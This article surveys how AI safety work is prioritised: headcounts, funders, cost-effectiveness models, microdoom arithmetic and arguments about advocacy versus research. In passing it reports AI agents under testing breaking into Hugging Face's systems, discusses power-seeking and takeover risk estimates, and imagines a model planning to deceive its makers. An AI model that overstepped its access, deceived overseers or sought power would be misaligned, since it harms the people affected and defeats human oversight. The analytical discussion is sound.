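# How people decide which AI safety work matters most, and how those judgements shape the field

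## Who decides which AI safety work matters, and what are they choosing between?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. One example is testing a chatbot before its release to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Some people use the term for harms of every size, down to a chatbot's effect on a lonely user's mental health. But much of the field formed around the fear that AI systems far more capable than today's could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. People who share that fear have limited money, staff and public attention to address it, and they disagree about where to direct them.

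An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A world dictatorship that used AI to make revolt permanently impossible would count as such a loss, even if it killed nobody. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, uses five claims to make the usual case for treating AI as an existential risk. First, people will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. Second, those systems may seek power to reach their goals. Third, they could succeed in disempowering humanity. Fourth, people might build them without enough safeguards despite the danger. Fifth, work on the problem is "tractable and neglected", meaning that effort helps and few people are working on it. Someone could accept the first four claims and still doubt that another researcher would make much difference.

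That doubt concerns marginal value, the good that one more unit of money or labour does, given what people already spend. If a hundred teams study the inner workings of AI models and two people draft AI laws, the next recruit may do more good by drafting, even if the first subject matters more overall. (A popular shortcut, the ITN framework, estimates marginal value from a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness.)

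Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contribution. An exchange in the comments on *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) gives an example. (EA is effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) Todd thought $1 billion might be worth several times as much in a new, independent foundation as with the field's largest funder. A reader replied that the new foundation would fund many projects the large funder would have funded anyway. Those grants would change little, except by freeing some of the large funder's money.

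A theory of change is the series of steps by which someone expects a piece of work to reduce risk. Someone drafting a bill on safety testing, for instance, expects a legislature to pass it, companies to run the tests, the tests to catch a dangerous model, and the company to hold that model back. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, wants an ideal policy to allow "a causal arrow" from its passing to "we survive". The closest thing he had seen to such a policy was a list of research questions that people might have to answer first.

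### The kinds of work

Technical researchers try to make AI systems themselves safe. Their work includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches its answers) and control (limiting the damage a model could do even if its goals were bad). Evaluators, such as the non-profit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, test models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. People who count the field's workers usually class evaluation as technical work.

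Governance researchers study which laws, standards and international agreements would lower the risk, and advocates try to get them adopted. Dickens emphasizes this distinction, citing Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that governance researchers outnumber advocates three to one. In its summary of his report, Rethink Priorities adds that research, whether technical or governance, reduces risk only when governments and companies act on it. That is true, but it applies more to policy papers than to technical results, since a researcher inside an AI company can sometimes change a model without waiting for a legislature.

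The remaining work affects risk through other people. Training programmes such as MATS pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. Support work includes management, recruitment, finance, event organising and grantmaking. A head of operations publishes nothing, but an organisation without one may be unable to take on its next five researchers. The value of this work depends heavily on what the field lacks. After more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior people, at two meetings in early 2024, Todd thought so many junior people had arrived that mentors and managers were plausibly scarcer again. By then, a training programme that had been easing a shortage of junior people might have been adding to the number waiting for mentors and managers.

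### How many people do it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the latest public count to cover the whole field. It estimates that the workforce in September 2025 was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in everything else. (Two people working half time make one full-time equivalent.) The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also estimated 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. The 2025 count should have a confidence interval too, but it doesn't give one.

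The author counted staff at organisations he could identify as doing AI safety work. He found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The count mostly leaves out university researchers who do relevant work under another label. Readers who knew particular organisations found errors in both directions. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, said it had about 18 technical staff, while the list gave 10. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge guessed that only a quarter or so of its 25 listed staff worked on anything specific to the risks of very advanced AI. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 workers in one row and 40 in the other.

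Counts inside the AI companies vary even more. For a March 2026 Bloomberg column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Parmy Olson asked the London firm Glass.ai to count safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 among more than 11,000 employees, a little over 3%. Its broad definition included people who protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in schemes that reward the reporting of software flaws. It found 119 people at Anthropic, compared with 40 on the September 2025 list. Anthropic said that even 119 "materially understates" the number, because safety is part of all its main teams' work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, and none of the three gave its own figure.

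Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a higher number in an undated reply to a reader. He was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, but not tens of thousands, work on misalignment alone (the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend). He said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates, not yet published at the time. No comparable count for 2026 seems to be public. The figure of 1,100 is therefore a fair estimate, give or take a few hundred, of staff at organisations that present themselves as part of the field. The number of people doing relevant work anywhere is probably a few times larger, but still small compared with the workforce of the companies that build the systems.

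### Four decisions, and who makes them

Funders decide which work to support, and the largest philanthropic one is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dickens notes that the AI Security Institute, the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also invited proposals. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as grantmakers in AI safety. In 2024, Todd complained that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor, had left funding even more concentrated in one foundation. He thought it unrealistic to expect any single team, however good, to have no blind spots, and he worried about the effect on people when their organisation and career depend on so few decision-makers.

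A researcher decides what to study, within limits that other people set. A doctoral student needs a supervisor who knows the subject, and an independent researcher needs a topic that a funder will support. In an AI company, managers divide staff and computing power between safety and everything else, and they can change that division later. Olson recalls that in 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment team" and promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research. Within a year the company had dissolved the team and its two leaders had left.

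80,000 Hours has unusual influence over newcomers choosing a career. It offers one-to-one advice, finds candidates for employers and runs a job board. Each adviser is expected to hold 10 to 12 calls a week, according to a recruitment notice (80,000 Hours, 2026). It also publishes a ranked list of problems to show where "additional people can have the greatest positive impact", according to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, so a terrible problem that already has plenty of workers could rank low. The same update placed AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control, near the top.

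80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains why the organisation narrowed its work to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Its staff thought that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that laws and norms were not yet settled, and that they were well placed to help more people act in the meantime. They also wrote that an early arrival was "far from guaranteed". If they have misjudged the date, many people will have based their careers on that mistake. Todd, by contrast, thinks the organisation was too slow to put more emphasis on AI after ChatGPT appeared.

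Campaigners decide which AI issues to bring to the public's attention. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, wants more employees, journalists and advocates to expose bad conduct at the companies, because he thinks events often move too fast for legislation. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that therefore seeks public attention as well as influencing people's careers. Other campaigners go to lawmakers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, describes a surge of interest in Washington after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that September. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went to meet one member of Congress, and about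 six came with questions. Yet the pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes, still found that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. With limited public attention available, campaigners have to choose whether to focus on extinction, lost jobs, the conduct of one company or something else.

Much of the argument behind these choices takes place on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong, where members post analyses and vote each other's posts up or down. The 2025 headcount, Todd's notes and Dickens's review all appeared on one or the other. People who award grants and jobs read and write there, although the sites themselves award neither.

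### Why the ranking is hard

Nobody has ever observed the outcome that AI safety work is meant to prevent. A charity that gives out mosquito nets can compare villages that received them with villages that did not, and adjust. AI safety researchers have only one human future to observe, and they would learn very little from it about any single project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research programme either did nothing, and left the chance of existential catastrophe at 10%, or worked, and cut it to 9%. If humanity then survives, that outcome had a probability of 0.90 if the programme did nothing and 0.91 if it worked. An observer who initially thought both equally likely should now give the programme a 0.91/(0.91 + 0.90) chance of having worked, or 50.3%, which is barely higher than before, even though cutting the risk by that much would be an enormous achievement.

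In practice, people judge safety work by intermediate results, such as a published finding, a new law or a model that fails fewer tests. These are worth having, but each is only as good as the theory of change that connects it to human survival. Accidents also provide evidence. The Hugging Face break-in showed that particular safeguards could fail in existing systems, but it is much harder to infer from it how much any given project has reduced the chance of a disaster thousands of times worse.

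With feedback this weak, people can disagree even about whether a kind of work helps or harms. Dickens favours advocacy, but he believes much past AI advocacy backfired because talk of AI's future importance encouraged people to build it. He thinks advocates could have foreseen this and can avoid it by stressing the danger. Some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, and he admits he does not understand why. With better evidence, one side would probably have persuaded the other by now.

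The people who rank AI safety work also tend to have a stake in the ranking. Researchers judge the importance of the subject they were trained in, and companies judge how much safety their own products need. Rethink Priorities' summary of Dickens's review opens by claiming that the field needs repeated scans of its gaps. That may well be right, but Rethink Priorities had just commissioned a study of this kind. Dickens says that he had three months for the review, spent an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis, and had no background in policy. He looked closely at only two areas, advocacy on existential risk and the effects of advanced AI on animals, partly because he thought he had the best chance of finding something promising there. He doubts that he would have recommended any alignment projects if he had looked at those too. Using an outsider would not obviously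 help, since most people who know an area well enough to judge it have already chosen to work in it.

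## How is the value of one more researcher or dollar estimated?

Nobody can observe how much risk a safety project has removed, so anyone who wants a figure for the value of another researcher or another dollar has to assemble it from parts. The ITN framework supplies the most widely used parts. 80,000 Hours defines them as ratios:

- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
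- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "share of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources". This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving 1% of a problem does 10 units of good, that 1% more resources would solve 0.1% of it, and that the field spends $10 million a year. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase, so it would solve 1% of the problem and do 10 units of good. If the field already spent $100 million a year and nothing else changed, the same $1 million would be a 1% increase and do 1 unit of good.

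The condition "nothing else changed" matters a lot. If I is the good done by solving the whole problem, R is the resources it already receives, and p(r) is the share solved once the field has r resources, then tractability is R·p′(R), where p′(R) is the slope of the curve at the current level of resources, and neglectedness is 1/R. Multiplying both by I gives I·p′(R), because R cancels. The size of a field therefore matters only through its effect on the slope. If each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem (logarithmic returns), the slope is proportional to 1/R, and a field half as large offers twice the marginal value. If the problem is a heap of rubbish and each tonne costs the same to remove, the slope is constant and neglectedness is irrelevant.

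### When is a small field a good bet?

Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect roughly logarithmic returns when nobody knows how hard a problem is. A solution might, for example, cost anything between $1 million and $1 trillion, with each doubling in that range equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Going from $1 million to $2 million then buys the same chance of success as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, at a thousandth of the price. He extends the argument to whole research fields.

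The argument weakens as people learn more about the problem. An article for the Global Priorities Project describes a task with an unknown part and a predictable, repetitive part of difficulty 1,000. No effort below 1,000 can finish the task, so the early doublings of effort don't help. COVID-19 vaccines are a real example. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because $2 million could not have paid for doses for billions of people.

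That example comes from a reader's comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post that bases its conclusion on logarithmic returns. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem would solve a tenth of it. One doubling would then completely solve a problem ten times as tractable. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to be a tenth solved, and few problems that anyone seriously considers are that hard. If that is right, importance and neglectedness decide most rankings, since both vary far more than a hundredfold. The post makes an exception for problems that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. Another reader noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, had said it saw no promising way to attack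 the core of the AI problem. Anyone who agrees with the institute can't assume that alignment research has ordinary returns.

Critics also complain that people count neglectedness more than once. A neglected problem tends to stay important because nobody has solved it, and to stay tractable because nobody has tried the easy approaches. Someone who scores importance, tractability and neglectedness out of ten may therefore reward the same fact three times. The usual remedy is to ask how important and tractable the problem would be if nobody were working on it, or to compare it only with equally neglected problems.

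Another complaint is that the formula is redundant, because anyone who can fill in all three ratios could have estimated the marginal value directly. Defenders reply that the pieces are easier to think about. Hardly anyone has an intuition about how much of AI safety another $1,000 would solve, but people can at least argue about what would happen if the field doubled. The critics have the better case when there is direct evidence of the marginal value, I·p′(R), but for AI safety there mostly isn't.

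Some work is also useful only once it is finished. A nearly finished vaccine protects nobody, and a nearly aligned superintelligent system might be no better than an unaligned one. If people know how much work is needed, every hour of it is worth the same, and finishing early brings no bonus. Cotton-Barratt replies that when people don't know how much is needed, each doubling of the work done has some chance of being enough, so the expected returns can still be smooth.

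The objection that I·p′(R) addresses least is that a field may be small for a good reason. One researcher who looked into adapting to extreme heat found no organisations working on it, and so nowhere to send money. An entrepreneur who finds an empty market should likewise suspect that others have tried it and left. But charities and universities don't pursue good done per dollar as hard as investors pursue profit, so their neglect of a problem is weaker evidence that it is hopeless. AI safety's small size can also be explained without assuming the work is hopeless, because the systems of concern barely existed until recently and the people who would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe are not paying customers.

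The size of the field also depends on where its boundary is drawn. If a problem is defined as narrowly as one poor person whom no charity has reached, it is entirely neglected and gets an infinite score, although helping that person is worth no more than helping their neighbours. The uncertainty is smaller for AI safety, but counting university researchers and company staff could raise the relevant workforce from 1,100 people to 3,300. Assuming logarithmic returns, the next person would then be worth a third as much.

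### Counting in microdooms

Models of AI safety careers measure "good done" as a reduction in risk. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million absolute change in the probability of existential catastrophe, such as a fall from 20% to 19.9999%. One set of models on the EA Forum uses microdooms to compare three assumptions about a field of 350 people. Their author calls the models "extremely naive and simple".

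The logarithmic version starts from an ideal workforce, N, that would reduce the risk by D. A field of n people achieves D × ln(n)/ln(N), which is zero for one person and the full D at the ideal size. Differentiating gives the contribution of the next person:

D ÷ (n × ln N)

With D = 20 percentage points, n = 350 and N = 100,000, the estimate is 0.20 ÷ (350 × 11.5), or about 49 microdooms per career. With the September 2025 workforce of 1,100, it drops by two thirds, to about 16, solely because the field is larger. The estimate is much less sensitive to the ideal size, N, which looks like the least certain input. Raising N a hundredfold, to 10 million people, only lowers the original 49 to about 35. The estimate is proportional to D, so someone who thinks the ideal workforce would cut risk by 2 points rather than 20 would get a tenth of each figure.

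The formula also implies that the first 350 people achieved about half of the total reduction, or 10 percentage points, because ln(350) is about half of ln(100,000). Anyone who doubts that the field had achieved a reduction anywhere near that large has reason to doubt the figure of 49 as well.

The linear model assumes no diminishing returns, so each recruit contributes equally. If growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut risk by 10 percentage points, each recruit averts about 10 microdooms.

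In the third model, people differ in how much they contribute. The author supposes that the existing 350 have together reduced risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect (a Pareto distribution). The mean contribution is 286 microdooms, but the median is only 31, and even the 90th percentile, 269, is below the mean. A newcomer with no idea of their own ability could reasonably use the mean. Within a few years, though, most people find out something about their ability, and most of them will learn that they should expect to contribute less than the mean.

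At Norwegian universities, about a fifth of tenured staff produce half of the published output, which is unequal but much less so than in the Pareto model. The number of papers is a poor measure of importance, though, and the value of research may be more concentrated. Nobody has shown that the 90% figure is right for AI safety.

The Pareto model's mean of 286 microdooms is an average, calculated by dividing what the field has achieved by the number of people in it. The logarithmic model's mean of 49 is a marginal figure, an estimate of what the next person would add. On the logarithmic curve, the first 350 people contribute an average of about 291 microdooms each, nearly six times the marginal figure, so the two models roughly agree about the field. Only the marginal figure is relevant to someone deciding whether to join.

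With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives in expectation. The charity evaluator GiveWell recommends charities that save a life for roughly $5,000, so saving 8,000 lives would cost about $40 million. The unit also lets people compare projects without first agreeing on how many people might live in the distant future, but they can still disagree about how long the danger will last. Two people might agree that a project would lower the risk by some amount over the next decade, but if one of them expects the danger to last for ten centuries, that person will count far fewer microdooms averted overall.

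### A student's calculator

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, deciding between AI safety and earning money to give away, posted a calculator that estimates the dollar value of a safety career. The student meant most of the inputs to be pessimistic, so that the result would be a minimum.

| Input | Default value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Wrongly attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
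| Length of career | 3.6 years, from graduation in 2029 until AGI | A forecast that the student misdated |
| Effect of doubling cumulative research | Cuts the risk by 5% of its size | A forum comment that suggested 5–10% |
| Researcher's output | 1.7 adjusted years, in a field total of about 15,000 | Norwegian publication records |
| Share that nobody else would have done | 30% | The student's judgement |
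| People at stake | About 90 billion | Birth data, plus guesses about other extinction risks and the chance of recovery |
| GiveWell's cost per life saved | $4,000, raised to about $5,400 | GiveWell's estimates, plus a guess that AGI may make some donations pointless |

By this estimate, the student would have to give GiveWell's charities about $5.1 million a year until AGI arrived to do as much good as they would by becoming a safety researcher.

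In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate of the risk was 25%, not 0.75%. The student had used the AI model Claude to find sources and could not say where the lower figure came from. The student then warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Replacing 0.75% with 25% multiplies the result by 33, to about $170 million a year if nothing else changes. The Samotsvety member thought that the other defaults looked reasonable and that the argument for safety work was stronger than before.

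A better forecast wouldn't make the calculation reliable, because nobody has measured how much doubling the amount of research would change the risk. The 5–10% figure seems to come from a 2022 comment on an earlier estimate, and the commenter only described what would follow "if" a doubling had that effect. The 30% for replaceability is also a guess, but it could be improved, since employers know who came second for each job. The calculator also has no input for the chance that safety research does harm.

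Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. Using the table's figures and $4,000 a life, that makes the whole career worth about $6.6 million, but the student reports $13.6 million. The higher figure is close to what you get by dividing the risk reduction from three doublings equally among all 15,000 researcher-years. The spreadsheet may therefore be calculating an average value, while the decision depends on the marginal value.

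The student chose GiveWell as the comparison to persuade people who care about global health and doubt the danger from AI. Someone who already accepts the case for AI safety would more naturally compare the career with paying for another safety researcher. One reader noted that matching the career that way would cost far less than $1 million a year.

The logarithmic model's estimate is more than a thousand times the calculator's when both are expressed in microdooms. The calculator's $13.6 million is equivalent to 3,400 lives at $4,000 each, which is about 0.04 microdooms with 90 billion lives at stake, while the logarithmic model gave 49. Much of the difference comes from the effect of a doubling, which cuts the risk by about 1.2 percentage points in the logarithmic model and by less than 0.04 of a point in the calculator. Both authors nevertheless concluded that safety careers are extraordinarily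 valuable.

### How much risk must a billion dollars remove?

Some modellers instead estimate how effective safety spending would have to be to beat a good alternative. In 2023 Rethink Priorities compared 12 hypothetical projects with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. It found that a project that reduced risk by more than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars was, in expectation, at least ten times as cost-effective as the nets. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or 100 microdooms.) The analysts required a factor of ten because they thought their models were too imprecise to distinguish smaller differences.

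The report bases the threshold on deliberately modest assumptions about the future. It counts only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, assumes a population and quality of life similar to today's or slightly better, and gives no weight to animals when valuing the prevention of extinction. Eight billion people living for 150 years is 1.2 trillion years of life, and 1.5 basis points of that is 180 million years. For a billion dollars, that is 180 years of life per $1,000, compared with the report's estimate of about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000 for the nets.

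Other assumptions favor safety work. The report assumes that every project does good on average, and that backfiring always does less harm than success would do good. If a project has a 45% chance of backfiring when it has any effect, even a slight aversion to making things worse is enough to change it from good to bad. The result also depends on what safety work is compared with. When the analysts used Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer, campaigns against cages came out ahead of every safety project they considered possible.

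The career models can be compared with the threshold of 1.5 basis points per billion dollars if we assume that a researcher costs $250,000 a year, an invented figure. The logarithmic model's 16 microdooms, spread over a 30-year career, come to about 21 basis points per billion dollars, well above the threshold. The student's original calculator gives about 0.4, but with the forecasters' real figure of 25% it gives about 14, so the mistaken input was enough to put safety work below the threshold.

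Rethink Priorities also built a general tool for comparing existential risk, global health and animal welfare. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity. The tool draws a value from every range, calculates a result, and repeats this 150,000 times (a Monte Carlo simulation). If the model allows for a long future, existential risk work has by far the highest expected value on settings that the developers find plausible. But 150,000 draws are too few to estimate that value reliably, and the average settles only with billions of draws. With fewer, it swings between positive and negative from one run to the next, because a few extreme draws, in which humanity spreads through space for a very long time, outweigh all the others.

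The developers add that the tool draws each quantity separately, though some may be linked. If projects were more likely to backfire in scenarios where humanity expands quickly, the expected value of safety work could become massively negative. They call the tool inadequate for definitive comparisons, and its results support that judgement.

### Should anyone take the answers literally?

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against multiplying rough guesses together, declaring the result unbiased, and picking the option with the highest number. This method gives no extra weight to estimates backed by better evidence. A diner who used it would choose a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

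A beer-rating site that he describes avoids this by adding ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars, to every beer. A beer with three real five-star reviews then scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or 3.97. With a hundred such reviews, it scores 4.88. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what you believe about beers in general before tasting this one, and they affect the score less as real reviews accumulate.

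Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the equivalent for charities. Suppose that experience leads someone to expect actions to have values spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Someone else now claims that a certain action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Bayes' rule, for bell-shaped distributions, weights each figure by one over its squared standard deviation. The prior gets weight 1 and the claim gets 1/X², so the adjusted value is

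(X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X ÷ (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Beyond a certain point, a larger claim based on poor evidence should count for less than a smaller one. Karnofsky thought that the common practice of cutting estimates by 90% or 99% "to be conservative" was often far too small an adjustment.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates but not with using this particular prior. He argued that in extreme cases the values of actions don't follow a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, and that a prior that allows for rare, enormous successes shrinks large claims much less. Another reader, David Barry, showed that the width of the prior also matters. He started from a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saved a life for about $100, and supposed that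 the figure came from the best 5% of programmes. The expected cost per life saved for a typical programme is then $260 if nearly all programmes lie within a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, and $4,500 if they span a ten-thousandfold range.

Karnofsky's argument is strongest against people who say that any imaginable chance of preventing extinction must beat every other cause. It applies less to the microdoom models, in which a whole field can lower the risk by several percentage points and one person's share is small mainly because the field has many people. But he also advised asking how much of the variation between estimates reflects real differences and how much reflects error. The career models' estimates range from 0.04 to 286 microdooms, and error must account for most of that variation. He put more trust in conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis, whereas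 these models all depend on a guess about what more researchers achieve.

Such figures go wrong even in global health, where researchers can run trials. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* describes serious flaws that its staff uncovered in a leading source of such figures for aid programmes.

Choosing the project with the highest estimate makes the errors worse. Suppose ten projects are each worth 10 units, and an evaluator's estimates are off by about 3 units in either direction. On average, the best-looking project will appear to be worth about 14.6, purely by luck. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) connects this effect, called the optimizer's curse, with Karnofsky's argument. It also finds the ingredients of the curse (uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option) in informal judgements about charities, so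 donors don't avoid it by giving up explicit calculations. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should be slower to act on shakier reasoning, even when the final probability, adjusted for all these doubts, is the same.

The best defence of rough models is that they reveal where people disagree. A reader of *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* thought a key use for it was finding where its results clashed with considered judgement, and then working out which should change. Karnofsky conceded that outsiders can check a formula, whereas trusting your gut can be an excuse for believing what you like. For example, a forecaster found the mistake in the student's calculator within months because the student had written down a number and a source. Nobody could have corrected a general feeling that safety work is important that way.

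This defence justifies building the models, and acting on them when the gap between two options is far larger than the likely error. The student suggested a minimum gap of fivefold, and Rethink Priorities used tenfold. Even tenfold looks low, given that estimates of the value of a single career differed by a factor of a thousand. None of the career models can help someone choose between kinds of safety work, because they assume the same returns for an interpretability researcher, an evaluator and a person drafting a bill.

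## When is "it would move the needle" a good argument?

People who don't trust the arithmetic often say instead that a piece of work would or wouldn't "move the needle". They may mean that it would noticeably change the probability of catastrophe, that it addresses the part of the problem that decides the outcome, or that it would change what powerful people do. A project can do one of these without doing the others.

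### What people mean by it

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has estimated how much the risk of an AI takeover differs between two scenarios. "Plan D" is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each AI company are trying to put safety measures in place. "Plan A" is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He first put the risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. Getting down to 7% would take a nearly ideal version of Plan A, and he has since raised his Plan A estimate to about 19%.

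A fall of 26 percentage points would be noticeable, but it would come from a change in world politics that one campaigner can only make slightly more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred extra campaigners raised the chance of Plan A by 1 percentage point. Together they would cut the risk by 0.26 of a percentage point, or 26 microdooms each. "Noticeable" is the wrong test for an individual, because nobody would ever notice one campaigner's effect, yet at 8,000 lives per microdoom each would save about 200,000 lives in expectation.

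Greenblatt's estimates appear in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA. The title is a claim about which part of the problem decides the outcome. The organisation SaferAI rates the best AI company at 35%, but a company that adopted every good practice already in use across the industry would score 59%. Companies could therefore improve a lot without new research. The ratings don't show how much of the remaining 41% depends on research and how much on known measures that no company has adopted.

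*Reshaping the AI Industry*, a 2022 LessWrong essay, went further and called getting the industry to take the risk seriously "a necessary and sufficient condition for survival". A commenter objected that this would only provide more time, because someone would still have to solve the technical problem before computing became cheap enough for a hacker to build an unsafe system in a basement. The author replied that the condition was sufficient only in the sense that the existing safety community could then leave the remaining work to the industry. That is a much weaker claim, since humanity would still need both the political change and the technical solution.

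CeSIA's head also wants people to judge governance work by "minds moved", meaning its influence on powerful people. The essay sorts policymakers into four levels, from those who have only heard that serious people are worried to those who push for safety even when it harms their own interests. One of its success stories is Samuel Buteau, who worked alone in Canada for the campaign group ControlAI. He assembled a cross-party group of MPs who signed a public statement, and parliamentary hearings followed. The hearings are good evidence that he changed what politicians did, but much weaker evidence that he made a catastrophe less likely.

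Technical work can fail at the same point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines an interpretability researcher who finds signs that a model may be planning to deceive its makers. Managers ask what to do about it, nobody knows, and the project continues unchanged because competitors are close behind.

### How efforts combine

How much a small improvement to one safeguard matters depends on whether every safeguard has to work or any one is enough. Suppose humanity has five safeguards against a dangerous AI system, and each has an independent 80% chance of working. If all five have to work, the chance of success is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, and raising one safeguard to 90% lifts that to 36.9%. If any one of the five is enough, the chance of success is already 99.968%, and the same improvement lifts it to 99.984%.

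The improvement raises the chance of success by 4.1 percentage points when all five safeguards must work and by 0.016 points when one is enough, a 256-fold difference. The ranking reverses if we compare relative reductions in risk, because the improvement halves the remaining risk when one safeguard is enough but cuts it by only 6% when all must work.

The quality of the other safeguards also matters. If all five must work but each of the other four has only a 20% chance of working, raising the fifth from 80% to 90% again adds only 0.016 percentage points. An improvement can be nearly worthless because the other safeguards will probably be enough without it, or because they will probably fail anyway.

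The same arithmetic limits arguments about bottlenecks. Suppose all five safeguards must work, four have a 90% chance of working, and one has a 20% chance. Adding ten points to the weak safeguard raises the overall chance of success by 6.6 points, while adding ten to a strong one raises it by 1.5. Work on a strong safeguard is worth less than a quarter as much, but it would still be the better buy if it cost a fifth as much. So even if political will is the weakest part, some research could be worth funding ahead of some advocacy.

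Efforts at persuasion may add up in yet another way. In an essay, CeSIA's head cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. If the most effective method known "moves the needle so little", CeSIA's head argues, a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing. The essay's conclusion is that advocates need many more meetings, because officials take a problem seriously once several independent people have raised it. On that view, a second organisation making the same case still adds something, unlike a second copy of a research paper.

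This could well be right, but the doorstep study doesn't show that it is. Small effects add up to a large one only if later conversations build on earlier ones, and a minister's adviser is in a very different position from a voter at the door. The author also runs an organisation that holds such meetings, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

### Counting progress in log-odds

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's chance of survival was so low that doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%". He proposed that people should aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity", and he defined dignity as humanity's log-odds of survival. (The title he gave the proposal was an April Fools' joke, but the argument was serious.)

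The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A 50% chance of survival has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A 2% chance has odds of about 0.02 and log-odds of about −3.9. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.105, whatever the starting chance. That raises a 2% chance by about 0.2 percentage points and a 50% chance by about 2.5.

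Yudkowsky measures progress in bits, each of which doubles the odds of success. One bit raises a 0.1% chance to only about 0.2%, which looks negligible, but ten bits would raise it to about 50%. Log-odds therefore show early progress that is hard to see in percentages. He warned readers not to expect ten bits, because he thought a handful of projects would each contribute a little and bad news would outweigh those gains.

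Counting in log-odds doesn't change how two projects rank if their effects are certain and they start from the same chance of survival, because the one that adds more log-odds also adds more percentage points. It does matter when someone compares AI safety with another cause, because the expected number of lives saved depends on the change in probability. A given gain in log-odds saves about twelve times as many lives in expectation at 50% as at 2%. Yudkowsky took this into account in his own life, writing that he had worked hardest when survival seemed around 50% likely and was now trying a little less hard.

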